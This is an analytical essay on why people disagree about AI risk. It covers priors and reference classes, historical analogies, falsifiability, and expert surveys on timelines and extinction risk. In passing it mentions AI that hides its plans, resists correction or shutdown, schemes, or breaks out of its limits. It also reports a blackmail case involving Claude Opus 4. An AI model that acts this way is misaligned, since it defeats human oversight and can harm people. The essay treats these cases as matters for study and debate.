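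| In December 2026 | In a sudden takeover by AI | In gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The finders warned the defenders | The AI would hide its plans | People could see the trend but might not agree that it was harmful |
| A replacement was ready | People would need a way to shut the AI down, prepared in advance | People could keep important roles for themselves, at a cost |
| The weakness could not adapt | The AI would resist correction | Those who profited would resist correction |
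| Defenders had at least some months | They might have no time | They might have decades |

A company catching an unreleased model scheming and reporting it would be the case most like the cryptography disclosure. Recovery is quite plausible in that case if the company's tests work and somebody has a remedy. It is much less plausible if the first clear sign of trouble is an AI that people can no longer switch off.

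Preparing remedies in advance is therefore worthwhile on either view, and MIRI's proposed off switch and Narayanan and Kapoor's early warning systems are both attempts to do so. But the two sides disagree about who should have powerful AI. An off switch requires governments to keep advanced systems in a few monitored places, while the fourth group of resilience measures would spread them widely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible for competition policy or the choice of regulators, which governments can revise, but it doesn't work for open releases, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that if their view of AI is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

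## Historical analogies and starting beliefs

People often choose an overall view of AI by asking what it resembles. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, while people who fear human extinction tend to compare it to the arrival of a more capable species. People rely heavily on such comparisons because there are no records of past superintelligences.

An estimate is easy to make when records exist. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure, which anyone could check from the same sources, with the p(doom) estimates of today's AI researchers.

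To estimate the chance of an outcome from AI using history, a person has to pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar, and count how often the outcome occurred in it. If it never occurred, an estimate of zero would be too confident. A standard correction, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) when the outcome occurred in *s* of *n* cases. Someone who counts 1,000 inventions, none of which ended civilization, gets about 0.1 percent, while someone who counts only the 20 most important technologies gets about 4.5 percent from the same history.

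Most people also give some weight to more than one reference class. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent if AI is like past inventions and 60 percent if it is like encounters with more capable rivals. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the rival analogy fits should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.7 percent, while someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance should put it at 18 percent, about 26 times as high. Counting more inventions would hardly change either estimate.

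### Four comparisons

| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers | Large gains after a delay, and accidents that people learned to prevent | Slow spread, ordinary growth, manageable harm |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Economies began to grow many times faster | Growth far above anything on record |
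| More capable species and conquerors | Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived, and Spain destroyed the Aztec empire | People lose control to something that outcompetes them |
| Failed predictions of doom | The disaster did not come | The warnings will look foolish |

The first two comparisons lead to very different growth forecasts. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle considers three Anthropic scenarios, with annual growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent. Broadband internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, raising it to around 5 percent. Coyle likens the highest scenario to China's rise from poverty over a quarter of a century.

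The comparison with China, if anything, understates how unusual growth of 15.4 percent a year would be in the United States. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year in its best decades, which multiplies output by 11 in 25 years, while 15.4 percent would multiply it by 36. China could also adopt technology that richer countries had already developed, and the United States would have no more advanced economy to copy. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy says there is good reason to give explosive growth some chance, because growth has accelerated before and has sometimes reached double digits. But he notes that economists don't usually credit those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that several transformative technologies since the first industrial revolution did not lead to explosive growth.

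People who expect an explosion look further back. The economist Robin Hanson roughly estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. Another step as large as either of those would make it double every three weeks to three months. This is very weak evidence for a forecast, because there are only two cases, the figures for the distant past are guesses, and neither case establishes that a third step is due or that AI would cause it.

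Many predictions of doom have failed, including some by careful people. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a single government. None of these happened. Russell's mistake is a warning to anyone who lists possible outcomes of AI and is nearly certain that one of them will occur. But it doesn't show that nuclear war was unlikely, since humanity may have avoided it by luck.

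This class also mixes groundless prophecies with warnings that people acted on. In 1889 an overhead wire in New York electrocuted a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, in front of a crowd, and the public demanded that companies bury their wires. The fear of electricity came to nothing partly because people acted on it, and a historian who counts it only as a false alarm leaves that out.

### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

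A reference class supplies a *prior*, the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Bayes' rule says how far the evidence should move it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

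The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a piece of evidence is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. For someone with a prior of 20 percent, the odds that AI is dangerous rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56 percent. For someone with a prior of 0.1 percent, they rise from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of 0.5 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first now thinks AI is more likely than not to be dangerous, while the second still thinks this is very unlikely.

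More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together.

| Independent pieces of evidence | Prior of 0.1 percent | Prior of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86% |
| 3 | 11% | 97% |
| 5 | 76% | 99.9% |

The pieces have to be independent, though. Ten essays that repeat one argument count roughly once.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the dispute over growth between economists and the AI industry to starting beliefs. Its author, a skeptic who took part in the 2023 debate, thinks neither side has persuaded the other because both sides' arguments are weak. The results of growth models, for example, depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions. People are then left with their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

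The author admits that this is close to a tautology if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong an argument would have to be to persuade someone. After superforecasters and AI experts exchanged arguments in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 percent. To get from the first figure to the second, a superforecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't, and it is hard to think of any argument in this debate that strong.

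AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which the range of growth forecasts comes from three assumptions that each imply predictions people can already test. The two diagnoses are compatible, because testing the assumptions could produce the strong evidence that years of argument have not.

People can disagree because they have different priors, but also because they assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation between Ege Erdil of Mechanize and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about four would cover most of that gap. But they also disagree about how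 much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice, and seeing more nice behavior won't settle that disagreement.

Two people can start with the same estimate of the danger from AI, see the same evidence, and end up disagreeing. Suppose both start at a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous, then watch it behave well for five years. One thinks a year of good behavior is twice as likely if AI is safe as it is if AI is dangerous, so her odds of danger halve every year and her estimate ends below 1 percent. The other thinks a dangerous AI would behave just as well until it was strong enough to overpower people, so he stays at 20 percent.

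Some priors may not come from evidence. Fisher and Severini cite an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". He may have been half joking. Still, other people have less reason to accept a prior based on temperament than one based on a list of cases, because they can at least argue about the list.

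### How to test an analogy

People can also argue about whether AI belongs on the list. A reasonable test has three steps:

1. Name the features that caused the old outcome, asking of each whether things would have gone differently without it.
2. Check whether AI has those features.
3. Derive a prediction that a rival analogy denies, and see which one comes true.

#### Factory electrification

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners stacked machines on several floors to keep them close to the shaft. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced only the engine, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-story buildings.

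Three things seem to have caused the delay of nearly 40 years. The old factories still worked, so scrapping them was expensive. Nobody knew the best new layout until people had tried several. And electric motors couldn't help redesign the factories.

AI shares the first feature only partly, because much of it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. It shares the second, because firms have to find out by trial which work to hand over to it. The third mostly does not apply, because AI can help plan the redesign.

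So the analogy supports a delay, but probably one shorter than 40 years. Computers are an intermediate case. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, a conversation with Krugman, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson recalls that Time magazine made the computer its "machine of the year" around 1982. US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1990s, when it more than doubled to about 3 percent a year, which he attributes partly to the internet.

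If AI is like the electric motor, firms that buy it and change nothing else should gain little, while firms that also reorganize should gain much more. The rival comparison, with a remote employee, implies that both kinds of firm should gain soon. Economists can test these predictions by comparing firms that use the same tools, without waiting to see what happens to the whole economy.

#### The conquest of Mexico

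Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Steel and horses helped the Spaniards but were not enough on their own. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed hundreds of them. The Spaniards won in 1521, after smallpox had killed a large share of the inhabitants and with an army that consisted mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. The conquest is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears for a small group with better technology overpowering a far larger society.

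| What caused the defeat | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| The Aztecs' enemies joined the invaders | Perhaps. Companies and states might help an AI that gives them an edge over their rivals |
| Smallpox killed the defenders and largely spared the Spaniards | Not by accident. An AI would have to make such a weapon itself |
| The Spaniards had their own aims and took orders from nobody in Mexico | Disputed |
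| The Aztecs had almost no chance to study the newcomers first | Mostly no. Developers build and test AI, though it may behave differently in tests |

The comparison with the conquest of Mexico is weaker than it first looks, and the part that remains valid concerns division among the defenders more than intelligence. If AI resembles the conquest, people will keep using systems they have good reason to distrust, because switching them off would help a competitor. If it resembles electrification, owners will withdraw a faulty system until somebody repairs it. Recording what companies do after they catch an agent breaking out of its limits would help test which analogy fits better. If a company routinely withdrew such agents while its rivals gained ground, that would be evidence against the conquest analogy.

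#### Evolution and upbringing

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, apply much the same test to MIRI's comparison of AI training with evolution. They argue that natural selection has only loose control over what animals want because it acts on the genome, which holds little of the information in a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think a human upbringing is the better comparison. Their example is that a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly grow up to condemn it too.

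In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies point by point and objects that cultures have long condemned extramarital sex without preventing it. The two examples fit together quite well, because upbringing reliably teaches people what to disapprove of but is less reliable at controlling what they do. Barnett and colleagues have found a real flaw in the evolution analogy, but their replacement is less reassuring than they want it to be.

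### Sudden jumps in past technology

Someone who relies on one analogy can choose it because it supports the conclusion they want. AI Impacts tried to use history more systematically by gathering data on dozens of technological trends and looking for abrupt progress. Its researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 120 units at once, the jump would count as about 120 years of progress.

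They found ten events that clearly put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Nuclear weapons produced the largest modern jump, an increase in explosive energy per unit of weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

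The study supports a claim by Barnett and colleagues that most technologies develop incrementally, from which they infer that people will encounter AIs of intermediate power before any that could take over. The study also shows that exceptions exist, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers looked for trends where a jump seemed likely.

A jump in one measure also doesn't have to mean a jump in every measure that matters. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made explosive energy cheaper, and the United States had only a handful of them in 1945. An intelligence explosion could be dangerous even without a jump. If progress followed a smooth curve but went from weak systems to overwhelming ones in a few months, people would have little time to learn from the stages in between.

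### Can today's AI count as evidence?

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be false. Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory isn't falsifiable. They ask for predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for someone to produce a hostile superintelligence. They say the theory makes no definite predictions about these earlier systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives. By that reasoning, they say, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

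An astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also predict where the asteroid will be tomorrow night, and people believe the impact forecast because the smaller forecasts keep coming true. The doom argument has no such record of smaller forecasts. This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 99.5 percent, because a model of AI precise enough to justify that figure should also make other precise predictions.

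S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take power, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. If so, the good behavior of today's models is little evidence about their aims. This is a fair reply, because a theory can be true and still be hard to test.

But the reply has a problem, because Yudkowsky and Soares do use today's models as evidence when those models behave badly. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of cases, including one in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and another involving blackmail by Claude Opus 4. An observation can raise the probability of a theory only if its absence would have lowered it. So if bad behavior is evidence for their theory, good behavior must be evidence against it, though it can be weaker evidence. Suppose a new model has a 30 percent chance of misbehaving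 in some striking way if the theory is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. If the theory starts at a probability of 20 percent, a misbehaving model raises it to 43 percent, and a well-behaved one lowers it to 16 percent.

Barnett and colleagues also deny that the six cases support the theory, because blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings and the theory predicts alien ones. S.K. points to stranger behavior, such as the version of GPT-4o that wrote obsessively about spirals and got users to post about them on Reddit. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring either, given what humans have done to each other, so the distinction matters less than either side suggests. But human drives would be easier to anticipate, which would be of some use to safety engineers.

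Whether evidence can test a theory also depends on which rival the theory is compared with. The doom-oriented position predicts very powerful AI, so it can lose to the normal-technology position if AI's effects stay modest. Accelerationists also predict very powerful AI, and their predictions differ from the doom-oriented ones only at the point where it either obeys people or doesn't. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, gives an example from the stock market. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to back their fears with investments, but they have mostly advised Yglesias to buy, for instance shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. An ordinary investor would therefore hear the same advice from both camps. If today's evidence can't distinguish the two positions, accelerationists are no more justified than MIRI in being sure of the outcome.

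The present-harms position has a similar problem. *The Reverent in the Right* (Recht, 2026) argues that good criticism of AI is a diagnosis and shouldn't have to compete as a forecast. In 2019, the computer scientist Ben Recht made a reading list of critiques that predate today's language models, and he finds that they all remain valid. He may well be right, because they are mostly about the people who build AI and the stories they tell. But if seven years of rapid progress didn't affect the critiques' validity, they can't help much in predicting what AI will do next.

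### Who has to prove what

Each side tends to place the burden of proof on the other. Williams puts the skeptics' case in terms of priors, saying that crazy things rarely happen and that the largest and fastest transformation in history happening within a few years would be very crazy. He calls this default skepticism and thinks it is far from conclusive.

In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to consider the claim as likely as not. Which claim is extraordinary also depends on the reference class. Extinction caused by a machine would be unprecedented, but so would people indefinitely keeping control of something far more capable than they are. People who invoke a burden of proof are often just restating a prior as if it were a rule of debate.

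Skeptics can also set a burden of proof that no forecast could meet. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI will probably surpass us by 2030 baseless, partly because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than we are. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this reasoning would rule out predicting any invention, since anyone who could specify an invention that fully would already have most of it. The argument also fits AI unusually badly, because training finds the operations and developers seldom know what they are. Hattiangadi's doubts about the date could still be right for other reasons.

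The burden of proof is different for a decision than for a belief. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of committing genocide and an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia, and says nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. More generally, if a halt would cause a loss of *C*, a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and the halt would prevent the catastrophe, then halting is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds *C*/*L*. If *L* is 100 times *C*, any probability above 1 percent justifies halting.

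Barnett and colleagues show that Yudkowsky and Soares have not justified near-certainty, but they don't show that the probability is below 1 percent, or below whatever threshold the formula gives. The formula can also support their side, because a halt that delays cures for decades has a large *C*, and a halt that rival countries ignore may prevent nothing.

### Arguments or worldviews?

The journalist Sigal Samuel doubts that people can settle the disagreement by weighing one argument at a time. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she says she found the doom case and the normal-technology case each compelling until she read the other. She concludes that each is a worldview, made up of basic assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts support each other so well that a faulty one is hard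 to spot from outside.

People who work on policy also encounter different starting beliefs in conversation. In the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, a researcher describes AI discussions in which someone says "You don't get it" halfway through and then has to explain an entire outlook. The researcher responded by writing down and publishing the assumptions, mental models and value-based opinions behind their own views.

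Samuel is right that the parts of a worldview fit together. She counts methods for interpreting evidence among those parts, which helps explain why the same well-behaved chatbot reassures one person but not another. But she also recommends examining the parts separately, which only makes sense if someone can accept one and reject another. People often can. For example, a person can accept MIRI's view of how fast AI will improve and reject its view of what goals AI will have. Erdil helped write the essay that likened Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, while Kokotajlo's group published a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone. Patel expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought, including that the world needs a plan for either outcome.

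## What expert surveys can and cannot show

Asking many experts the same questions can show how common a view is among them, which a conversation between two forecasters can't. Several groups have run such surveys, but the results usually reach the public as a single date or percentage, without the wording of the question or the range of answers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked AI researchers much the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the latest survey with published results at that point was from October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release.

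For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues sent a survey to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent.

The best-known result is the 2023 respondents' combined forecast of a 50 percent chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

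Few respondents were as pessimistic about advanced AI as Yudkowsky or as optimistic as Andreessen. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

The surveys also covered some of the premises behind these views. Respondents read a short argument for an intelligence explosion that would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after it could do every task, and a 60 percent chance after 30 years. These medians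 barely changed between 2016 and 2023, although the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the last two waves.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts every month, along with superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

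The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, then gave a year, assuming this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80 percent. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

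The experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall forecast of a 40 percent chance by 2050, rather than 50 percent.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

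On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. That is about ten years later than the AI Impacts date, even though the LEAP milestone leaves out physical work and the LEAP forecasts came after more than two further years of fast progress. LEAP's definition requires a product on the market, which may explain some of the difference. The mix of experts may explain more, since fewer than a quarter of the LEAP experts in the second wave were computer scientists.

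### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do by 2030.

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
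| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of my current work | 5% (workers only) | More than half |

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also found that, among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. So the two groups seem to share an assumption about how AI's abilities affect jobs, but differ in their forecasts of those abilities.

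The question about people's own work is a poor measure of the gap because the two groups do different work. A nurse and a programmer could have identical beliefs about AI and still give very different answers about their own jobs. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have this problem, though it can't show which group is right. Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology, but they also chose to work for a company whose plans depend on rapid progress.

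### How much the wording matters

Some AI Impacts respondents estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. This milestone sounds almost the same as machines doing every task.

| Survey | 50 percent chance for every task | 50 percent chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
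| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 survey's forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years, and the gap was even wider in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the respondents dated full automation of occupations, they had considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about specific jobs may have made the difficulties more vivid. Whatever the cause, people can make AI sound imminent or remote by choosing which of the two dates to quote.

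The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. A change that large would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

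AI Impacts replies that someone who means a tiny number would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. It adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. These points are reasonable, but showing the lightning example to a random half of the next sample would be an easy way to check.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent for the broadest question, about AI causing such an outcome in any way, and 10 percent for a narrower question, about people's inability to control AI causing it. These medians are inconsistent, because an outcome must be at least as likely as any one way it could happen. But the inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from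 5 to 10 percent when only a few answers change. The proportion of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent for the broad question and 51 percent for the narrower one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of average makes a larger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the broad question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Forecasts of dates involve even more choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps depend on judgment.

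Even the word "catastrophe" can be misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and then answer again. Its examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. If those risks were independent, there would be roughly an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by then. Because a catastrophe could be a loss of that size, this estimate is not as close to MIRI's position as it sounds.

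The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own survey questions. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected. The two are quite different, since someone sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

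### Who replies

Suppose a survey about AI goes to 1,000 people in a field where 20 percent are worried about it. If 30 percent of the 200 worried people reply and 10 percent of the other 800 do, the survey receives 60 replies from worried people and 80 from the others. Worried people then make up 43 percent of the replies, more than twice their share of the field, and sending the survey to more people would not correct this if the response rates stayed the same.

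In a letter to the 100 most cited people in AI, the organizers of an early survey, from 2012 and 2013, wrote that the answers would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". But the same letter, which Bostrom and Müller reproduce in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), announced that the results would appear in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This gave anyone who thought the subject silly a good reason not to reply.

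AI Impacts took more care to limit response bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid people to take part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calculates that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the share of all researchers who give the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance would be about 20 percent, rather than the survey's 40 percent. The commenter doubts that the real difference in response rates is nearly that large, because the invitation gave worried researchers little reason to reply more often.

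The best evidence that an influx of worried activists did not greatly raise the figure comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Among those who had talked about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5 percent, the same as among all respondents. But only about 10 percent of respondents had taken a particular interest in the subject, so the 5 percent figure comes largely from people who had not studied the question.

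Without such precautions, selection bias can dominate a survey's results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk at around 50 percent before the discussion, ten times the median for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes some of this difference to slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys, but people who attend such an event are also not a random sample.

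Organizers also select people when they decide who counts as an expert. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. The academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than the company researchers were. Survey results about an intelligence explosion can therefore depend on the proportion of academics to company researchers in the sample.

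### What the experts are experts in

Grace and colleagues warn that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. They also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The survey's 2047 date is therefore a forecast of feasibility, and it has no bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that diffusion takes decades.

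Economists know more than computer scientists about diffusion, but most of them know less about where the technology is going. A panel such as LEAP includes both groups, and its overall median gives an economist's guess about future models the same weight as a computer scientist's. It would be more informative to report each group's answers separately and to give most weight to computer scientists on capabilities and to economists on growth. It is hard to say whose answers should count most on whether a superintelligence would obey people, because nobody has experience with one.

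### What a survey can establish

Surveys are useful for refuting false claims about what experts believe. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents, more than 1,500 people, gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 8 percent of everyone invited would still be worried. The claim that nobody is worried is therefore false regardless of who chose to respond, though who responded could greatly change an estimate of how many are.

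Repeated surveys also show when opinion shifts. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for machines that can do every task moved by one year. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved by 13 years. We can't tell from the survey what changed people's minds. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but GPT-4 and two widely publicized open letters about AI's dangers also appeared in that interval.

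The new date may not be more accurate than the old one. Grace and colleagues had more respondents in 2023 than in 2022, so they could measure average opinion more precisely, but they point out that individual forecasts had not converged. Averaging many forecasts cancels the errors that differ from person to person but not the errors that everyone shares, and people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably share several. The only way to find out how large those shared errors are is to compare forecasts with outcomes.

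### How to survey premises

One number can conceal opposite views. Two imaginary experts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 5 percent:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives this century | 10% | 90% |
| It has harmful goals, if it arrives | 70% | 10% |
| People fail to stop it, if it has harmful goals | 70% | 55% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
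| Catastrophe, if superintelligence is certain to arrive | 49% | 5.5% |

A and B seem to agree if a survey covers only catastrophe. But if both became certain that superintelligence was coming, A would be terrified and B would hardly react. A survey can reveal this difference only if it has separate questions about each premise. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for one premise in late 2025, when it asked about AI's role in AI research and development in the fourth LEAP wave, as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes.

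Asking people separately about their premises and conclusions can also show whether the two are consistent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked five groups for their economic forecasts, including academic economists, employees of AI companies and the general public. The median forecast of annual US growth was 2.5 percent in every group. Anthropic's researchers instead entered people's beliefs about AI into an economic model, which implied growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the median US adult and 17.1 percent for the median Anthropic staff member. The samples differ, but the gap is large. Either the model leaves out obstacles that people expect, or people haven't worked out what their own beliefs about AI imply.

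The last two premises in the imaginary experts' table are *conditional probabilities*, the chance of one thing if another happens. They help locate a disagreement. If two people expect the same growth in a world of rapid AI progress, they must disagree about whether rapid progress will come. If their forecasts for that world differ, they also disagree about its effects. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI would accelerate and how it would affect society under several hypothetical results. Because the pilot had only 18 participants, it was useful mainly for testing the questions.

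Researchers can also use conditional answers to check whether a respondent's estimates are consistent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent with rapid progress and 1 percent without it, should put the overall risk at 6.7 percent. If they say 2 percent when asked directly, at least one of their answers needs revising.

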